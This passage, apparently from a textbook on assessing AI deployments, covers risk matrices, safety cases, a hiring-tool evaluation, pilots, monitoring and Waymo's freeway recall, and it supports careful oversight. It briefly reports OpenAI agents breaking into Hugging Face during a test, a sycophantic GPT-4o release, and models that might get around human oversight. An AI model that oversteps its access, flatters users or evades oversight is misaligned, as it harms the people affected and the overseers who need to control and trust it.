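The Grok images had an identifiable cause, but AI's effects on work are much harder to trace. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

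The timing is consistent with chatbots replacing workers, but weaker demand or better websites could have produced the same curve. The Philippine industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, *The Straits Times*, 2026). That increase also has more than one possible explanation, since work may have moved there from more expensive countries. Comparing companies that adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not yet done so would give better evidence of whether chatbots caused the change.

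The music service Deezer (2026) says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent, typically by bots that play tracks to collect royalties. The low share of listening doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike the music, because Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. The figures also don't measure how much income human musicians have lost, and the upload count excludes any AI-generated track that Deezer's detector fails to recognise.

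The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* that the computers in the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, can draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 946 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. This is an upper limit, and the estimate does not cover actual consumption, emissions or the effect on local electricity bills. A benefits office also can't use it to work out how much of the total its email assistant causes. If each draft took one watt-hour, a made-up figure, 200,000 drafts a year would use 200 kilowatt-hours, much less than a typical household uses in a year. The office could reasonably cover this in one sentence of its assessment, although millions of such uses together are why companies build data centres.

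### Who should assess these effects

One view is that society-wide effects are a job for governments. An employer sees only its own applicants, so it can't know whether other employers rejected them too. It also has no mandate to decide how many call centre jobs a country should have, and if it gave up a useful tool out of concern for the labour market, a competitor might buy the tool instead. Bommasani and colleagues want public agencies to monitor monoculture. They point out that the yearly staffing reports US employers have had to file can't be used to link one person's results across companies, and suggest that agencies get data from the companies that sell hiring tools. The federal commission's vote to end those reports makes such monitoring less likely for now.

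The opposite view is that governments usually find out too late. Before the Grok images appeared, only Musk's companies knew when the editing feature would launch, what instructions Grok had and how many people would see it. Regulators opened their cases in January, after the damage, and had still not decided them in December. The DSA follows this reasoning by requiring platforms to assess the risks first. The reports by X and Meta show the weakness of this approach, because a company can leave out the risk that matters or describe it every year without reducing it.

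The two positions conflict less if each task goes to whoever has the information and can act on it. An employer can't measure exclusion from the whole labour market, but it can measure its own contribution to it. The tool's vendor can see results from many employers, often for the same people. Only a government can require several vendors to share comparable data, or decide what to do for workers who lose their jobs.

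### A proportionate review

How much effort a deployer should spend assessing its system's effects on society depends on how many people the system reaches, how many other organisations use it, and how easily people can go elsewhere.

| Use | Why the effect could spread | A reasonable review |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant at a benefits office | Other offices may use the same model and repeat the same wrong advice | An hour or two: note the volume of emails, and agree with other offices to share the errors they find |
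| Hiring tool at one employer | The same tool may reject the same people elsewhere | A few days: get figures from the software company, and give rejected applicants another route |
| Image editor on a large platform | Millions of people can use it within hours, and the results spread on the platform itself | A full assessment before launch, a release in stages, and an outside audit |

The employer in the middle row should ask the software company how many employers in the area use the same model, and what share of people who applied to several of them were not recommended at any. It should also ask what that share would be if the employers' decisions were independent, and for some measure of applicants' qualifications, because weak candidates will fail repeatedly with any tool. If the company refuses to answer, the employer has a reason to prefer a competitor, or at least to rely less on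 the score.

The employer could also have recruiters read a random 10% of the applications that the tool rejects. With 8,000 rejections a year and five minutes per application, this would take about 67 hours a year. A rejected applicant would have a 10% chance that a person reads their application. If all ten employers that share the tool did the same, and each drew its own sample, an applicant rejected by all ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being read by at least one. The recruiters would need the authority to put people back on the shortlist, and they should not see the tool's score before reading an application.

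## Deciding whether to deploy, and watching the system afterwards

At the end of the assessment, the employer has to decide whether to deploy its hiring tool, based on findings that can't be measured in the same unit. None of the 1,000 hidden instructions worked. The tool misses 1,400 qualified applicants a year, 800 of them from group B. It can infer that an applicant is pregnant, and the software company may be keeping copies of the CVs.

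The employer needs a method in which a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. Scoring each area out of ten and taking the average doesn't meet this need. With 9 for security, 8 for privacy, 8 for legal compliance and 3 for discrimination, the tool would average 7, and an employer with a pass mark of 6 would launch it, even though strong security does nothing for the 800 people in group B.

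### Risk matrices

A risk matrix avoids this averaging by rating each harm separately. Here is a simple one:

| Chance of the harm | 1–10 people harmed | 11–100 people | More than 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to just under 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose one fault has a 9% chance of harming 90 people, and another has an 11% chance of harming 12. The matrix rates the first fault low and the second medium, so the employer would deal with the second before the first. But the first would harm about six times as many people on average (0.09 × 90 = 8.1, compared with 0.11 × 12 = 1.3).

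Moving the 10% line to 8% would correct this pair but create the same problem for faults on either side of the new line. Very different risks can also fall in the same cell. A 0.1% chance of harming 11 people and a 9.9% chance of harming 100 both count as low here, although the expected number of people harmed is 900 times as large in the second case.

Cox (2008) examined the flaws of risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Matrices perform worst when the more likely harms are also the less severe ones. In that case, ranking the risks at random can be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains.

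For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix splits probability and severity at 0.5, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It rates a harm medium if one of the two numbers is above 0.5, and low if neither is.

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

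The harm with the lowest rating is more than twice as large as either of the others. AI systems often have this pattern of risks, with many small errors and a few serious ones.

The risk consultant Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, saying they help keep a workshop on track, prompt discussion that may be worth more than the rating itself, and direct managers to the biggest risks. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind them, rather than abandoning them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further than Cox and argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions in place of words.

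Ranges show how uncertain an assessor is. If the chance of a fault is between 2% and 15%, and it would harm between 20 and 200 people, the expected harm is anywhere from 0.4 to 30 people. A manager who sees that range may pay for more testing, whereas the word "medium" gives no reason to. However, guessed numbers can look more precise than they are. A risk matrix is a reasonable way to sort a long list in an afternoon, but the employer should not use it to make the final decision.

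### Criteria, limits and safety cases

An acceptance criterion makes the decision more predictable. The employer might require that the tool miss fewer qualified people than the recruiters do, and that neither group fare worse than it does now. Without such a criterion, managers who have paid for a product and seen its results can easily persuade themselves that a disappointing figure is good enough.

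Criteria set in advance can also be wrong, because the people who set them know little about the system at that point. An employer might demand a true positive rate of 90% and later discover that even its best recruiters reach only 60%. The employer should be able to change the criterion, but someone outside the project should approve the change and record the reason.

Some criteria are limits that no benefit can offset. An employer could refuse to use any tool that breaks the law or shows recruiters an applicant's inferred illness, however much time the tool saves. Such limits protect people who would lose out if benefits and harms were simply added up, because small gains for thousands can outweigh a disaster for one person.

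Absolute limits have drawbacks too. If the employer refused any tool that left either group even slightly worse off, it would have to reject one that found 1,000 more qualified people in group A but missed one more in group B. A limit of zero risk would rule out every system and every human recruiter. It is better to reserve absolute limits for severe or unlawful harms and to state them as a maximum probability wherever chance is involved.

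A safety case is a written argument, based on the criteria and the evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, uses one before it releases new software. The main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them.

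For the hiring tool, the main claim of a safety case might be that qualified applicants will be no worse off than they are now. This needs supporting claims about both group A and group B, and the claim about group B is inconsistent with the figures. The employer has to fix or explain that gap in the argument, which an average across both groups would have hidden.

The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want the system approved, and may collect only evidence that supports approval. A reviewer who did not write the safety case should therefore try to refute it, and have access to the test results the writers left out.

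#### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as part of a process that reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The earlier review matters because a capable model can do damage before any customer sees it. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

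OpenAI's older rules focused more on release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI did not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Only "Critical" capabilities also required safeguards during development. By August 2026, OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covered some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight.

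Reviewing a project in stages lets a company stop it while stopping still costs little. But if the same company writes the case for deployment, reviews it and makes the decision, outsiders have to trust that the reviewers were willing to say no. Publishing the review criteria and the number of models that failed would give outsiders some evidence to check.

### The options for the hiring tool

To judge the hiring tool, the employer has to compare it with the process it would replace. Suppose that without the tool, the recruiters wrongly reject 1,500 of the 3,000 qualified applicants each year.

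| Process | Qualified people missed in group A | In group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 1,500 |
| Current tool | 600 (33%) | 800 (67%) | 1,400 |
| A tool with equal error rates | 840 (47%) | 560 (47%) | 1,400 |

The current tool misses 100 fewer people in total than the recruiters did. It finds 300 more in group A but 200 fewer in group B, whereas the recruiters had treated both groups alike.

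These figures are estimates, because experts read only 400 rejected applications from each group. The tool's total has a margin of error of about 200 people, so its apparent advantage of 100 could be due to chance. For group B alone, the plausible range is roughly 650 to 940, which is entirely above the recruiters' 600. The employer therefore has better evidence that the tool harms group B than that it helps overall.

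The best argument for deploying the tool unchanged is that the 300 extra people in group A also deserve a fair chance. The tool is a net benefit if every missed applicant counts equally, but it becomes a net harm if a loss in group B counts more than one and a half times as much as a gain in group A. An employer might well give losses in group B more weight, since the tool creates a gap between the groups that did not exist before. The tool may also be unlawful, which would rule out deploying it whatever the weights.

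The software company could **change the tool** by looking for the cause of the gap, such as a penalty for career breaks, and removing it. A tool with equal error rates would miss fewer people in both groups than the recruiters do. This is the best result in the table, but nobody has shown that the company can build such a tool. The employer would have to test the new version on new applications, because a correction can fail in real use, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

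Recruiters could keep making the shortlist themselves and **restrict the tool** to finding rejected applications that deserve a second look. The tool could then add people but not remove them. If its mistakes and the recruiters' were independent within each group, the two together would still miss 300 people in group A and 400 in group B. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since recruiters and the tool may both mark down the same career gaps. Recruiters would save no time, because they would still spend about 833 hours on the 10,000 applications, at five minutes each, plus up to 100 hours on the 1,200 or fewer that the tool added.

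The employer could pilot the tool silently for a few months, while recruiters decide without seeing the scores. This would narrow the margins of error and harm nobody. A live pilot is harder to defend, because the employer already has good reason to expect that it would harm group B.

If the company can't fix the tool and the second look isn't worth the time, the employer can **refuse the tool** and keep its recruiters. The recruiters would still miss half of the qualified applicants, so the employer should look for other improvements, such as a second reader for borderline cases.

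Based on these figures, the employer should not deploy the current tool. It should ask for a revised version, test it silently, and let recruiters make the decisions in the meantime.

#### Who should decide

The choice between these options involves values as well as evidence, so the engineers who ran the tests should not have to make it. The software company should not make it either, because it wants the sale. An executive responsible for hiring should sign the decision and the reasons for it. But that executive may also gain from lower costs, so someone independent, such as a compliance officer who reports to the board, should be able to block a launch that breaks a limit.

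OpenAI divided the roles similarly in its 2025 framework. An advisory group of senior staff recommended safeguards, the leadership approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. An arrangement like this creates a record of disagreement but doesn't guarantee that leaders will take the advice. In the same month that it published the framework, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers were uneasy about it.

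Applicants should have a say earlier, when the employer chooses its criteria. They can explain how being rejected for a job they were qualified for harms them, which the employer can't learn from a vote of its executives.

### Whether to use AI at all

All of these options start from a product that someone has already proposed. Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that public bodies should first ask whether to use AI at all. They think too many state leaders take claims about its benefits at face value and go straight to planning how to introduce it. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees in a US survey said their agency had made an AI application available.

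To ask seriously whether it needs AI, an organisation has to describe its problem without mentioning AI. If the benefits office writes "we need a model to rank claims", the only question left is which model to buy. If it writes "400 of the claims we check each year contain errors, and checks leave honest people without money", it can consider solutions that don't need AI, such as making the form clearer or continuing to pay people during a check.

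The reply is that refusing to deploy also causes harm, which people notice less. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

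That result depends on how the early release affects later progress. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year in a city. A system that is 10% safer is available now, and one that is 90% safer will be ready in five years. Releasing the first system now prevents 100 injuries a year, or 500 over the five years. But if a bad crash turns the public against the technology and delays the better system by one year, the delay leads to 800 additional injuries, more than the early release prevented. If early use speeds up development instead, the case for releasing early is stronger.

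Waymo has an obvious interest in the argument, but it is sound within limits, because deciding not to use AI can also harm people. It is weaker when an organisation has a third option, such as a better-designed form, or when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.

### Pilots and rare harms

A pilot is a trial with a limited number of real cases. It is good at revealing common problems, such as a confusing screen or a large gap between groups. It is poor at revealing rare ones. If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in a pilot of n cases is:

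1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Cases | Chance of seeing the harm at least once | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, a 1,000-case pilot would miss it nine times out of ten, and a product with a million uses would then cause it about 100 times. Security tests have the same limitation, as the rule of three shows.

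The table's figures also hold only if someone notices the harm when it occurs. If staff recognise the harm only one time in five, the chance of finding it in 1,000 cases falls to about 2%. A larger pilot helps less than it seems to when the people harmed have no way to report it.

Releasing a system in stages reduces the harm it does before the developer notices a problem. Suppose one use in 10,000 causes harm, and the developer allows 1,000 uses, then another 10,000, then another 100,000, reviewing the results after each stage. The developer has about a 67% chance of seeing at least one case by the end of the second stage, and will almost certainly see one by the end of the third. By then about 11 people will have been harmed, on average, compared with 100 if the developer had allowed a million uses before looking. This only works if the developer pauses between stages, and some harms are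 too severe to discover this way.

### Monitoring

After the launch, the employer has to check whether the evidence behind its decision still holds. Drift, a change over time in the people, the data or the system, can make old test results unreliable. For example, a new training scheme might bring in applicants with a certificate that the tool has never processed. No single source of information will catch every problem.

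| Source | What the employer watches | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for drift | Selection rates by group, and the share of qualified people in a random sample of rejections | Small groups |
| Complaints | The number per 1,000 applicants, and what they are about | People who don't know that a tool scored them |
| Appeals | The share of rejections that a reviewer reverses | People who don't appeal |
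| Incident reports | Failures and near misses that staff record | Failures that staff don't recognise |

Checks on random samples are the most informative, because they don't depend on anyone reporting a problem. If recruiters read a random 10% of the applications that the tool rejects, they will read about 67 a month. At present, 17.5% of rejected applicants are qualified, so recruiters would expect to find about 12 qualified people in each month's sample. The employer might investigate whenever they find 20 or more.

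If the tool had not changed, chance alone would set off this alarm about one month in a hundred. If an update raised the share of qualified people among the rejections to 30%, the alarm would go off in slightly more than half of months and have a roughly 90% chance of going off at least once within three months. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

The benefits office should worry about a high success rate on appeal even if few people appeal. Suppose 80 of its 1,600 honest claimants appeal and 60 win. That 75% success rate suggests that many of the other 1,520 would also have won. The office would miss those people if it reported only the 60 who had a wrongly stopped payment restored that year.

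A single incident report can reveal a serious problem. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, reports that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle, had minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash the same day, and the regulator opened an investigation. One crash is weak evidence of how often the cars hit people, but investigators can still ask whether this car should have driven differently outside a school at drop-off time.

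To calculate an incident rate from reports, a regulator also needs to know how much people use the system. US rules make companies report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an insurer-funded institute, counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that were serious enough for a police report. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute concludes that the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

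#### Reassessment and stopping rules

The employer should decide before launch which events will reopen the assessment. These should include the changes that ISO/IEC 42005 covers, such as a new use or a new law, as well as an alarm from the monthly samples and any kind of harm that the first assessment did not list. Otherwise, each change may look too small to justify reopening the assessment, and the changes may add up to a system that nobody has assessed.

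A stopping rule specifies when to switch the system off, who can do it and what happens next. It makes sense to wait for a pattern of minor errors before acting, but a single severe error may be enough. If the tool showed recruiters one applicant's inferred illness, the employer could turn off the summaries that day and keep the rest of the tool running while it investigated.

An organisation can stop using an AI system only if it has another way to do the work. An employer that dismissed its recruiters after the launch would have nobody to read 10,000 applications, so its managers would be under pressure to keep a faulty tool running. It should keep enough trained staff to take over, or at least know how long it could leave the jobs unfilled. New York's MyCity chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its wrong answers, even though people could have used the official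 web pages it drew on.

The rule should also cover restarting the system. A fix that works in the laboratory is a reason to start a new pilot. The people who approve the restart should see evidence about the failure that led to the stop.

#### The European duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their life by collecting and analysing performance data according to a written plan. The July 2026 amendments kept this duty but made the plan more flexible, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template, but it must publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to uses such as hiring and welfare.

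Flexible plans suit products as different as a hiring tool and a heart monitor, but they will be harder to compare across developers. A bigger practical problem is that the developer must monitor the system using data that is often held by the deployer. With a hiring tool, for example, much of the data, such as who got an interview and who complained, is held by the employer. Their contract should state what the employer will send, how often, and with which personal details removed.

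### Waymo on streets and freeways

In 2026, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but California removed them from its freeways. An assessor can reconcile these facts by looking separately at the different places where the cars drive.

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel.

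| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. It raised the human figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, and adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

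IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more of them than human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall advantage is large.

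Critics can still object to the comparison with human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline, since human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In some of its tests, Waymo uses the stricter standard of a sober driver watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did compare its cars with newer ones, over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

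#### The closed lanes

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too little for a reliable result. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in late 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures.

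On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled the software. The recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* says that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned the cars to freeways on 25 June.

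On 5 November, three more cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite the earlier fix, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

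Waymo replied that the events on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. This is true but weak evidence of safety. The incidents in April, May and on 5 November add up to 16 entries into closures, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per entry is about 17%. The bound is higher if cars that entered the same closure together count as one trial.

Adkins had argued in July that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. This is a good way to judge average performance, which is excellent on city streets, but it can't show how the same software behaves in situations that are rare there. Repeated failures in one kind of place, after a repair meant to prevent them, are also data. The people most at risk were road workers on foot, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car and got no benefit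 from it.

The restriction kept Waymo's cars off freeways in California but let them continue on ordinary streets, and the company chose to stop freeway rides in its other cities. This removed the part that had failed and preserved a service with more than half a million trips a week. Inquisitr reports that passengers pay more for longer routes, and that freeways had shortened some journeys on the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take 45 minutes or more. If some of those passengers now travel with human drivers, they may be less safe, but nobody has enough freeway data to know.

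By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes one recall for driving into closed freeway lanes and another for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the first recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix. Waymo had handled an earlier recall similarly, limiting driving in certain weather and updating the cars' maps while it worked on a repair (NHTSA, 2026).

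Waymo must show the department that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California's freeways. Even a very low overall crash rate would not meet this condition. A good test would put the new software through many different closures, including layouts its engineers had not seen, with a trained driver at the wheel.

### Why public bodies withdraw systems

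Regulators forced Waymo to act, but public bodies often have to decide for themselves when to give up a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Doubts about whether a system worked were a common reason. Other reasons included legal challenges, criticism from campaigners and investigations by journalists, and many cases had more than one cause.

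*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studies 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It describes a process that starts when someone discovers the system or its effects. People then work out what is wrong, publicise it and argue with the organisation, which decides what to do. The steps can repeat. This suggests that outsiders need to know a system exists before they can do much about it, which is a practical argument for public registers like Amsterdam's.

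Both studies looked only at systems that organisations gave up, so neither can show how likely a harmful system is to be withdrawn. Even if a journalist's report preceded 20 of 61 cancellations, hundreds of similar reports might have changed nothing. To estimate the effect of such pressure, researchers would also have to follow systems that stayed in use despite it.

There is even less evidence on whether assessments change decisions. None of the six early red-team exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to withhold its model, though developers made or proposed changes. In Amsterdam, objections before the launch changed which facts Smart Check used, but the results of the live pilot ended the project. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, though national and international standards had encouraged organisations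 to adopt them.

These examples may make assessments look less useful than they are. When a manager drops an idea because of an early assessment, there is often no product, scandal or public record, so researchers who study launched systems will not count the case.

A government could collect better evidence of whether assessments change decisions by asking each project team to write down its planned decision before the assessment starts, then comparing it with the final one. If 5 of 50 teams dropped their plans and 15 changed them, the assessments probably had some influence, though a few teams might have changed their minds anyway. To estimate the effect of the assessments themselves, the government could randomly choose which low-risk projects get a full assessment and which get a short one. It would then have to follow the people affected for a year or two to find out whether the changed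 decisions were better.
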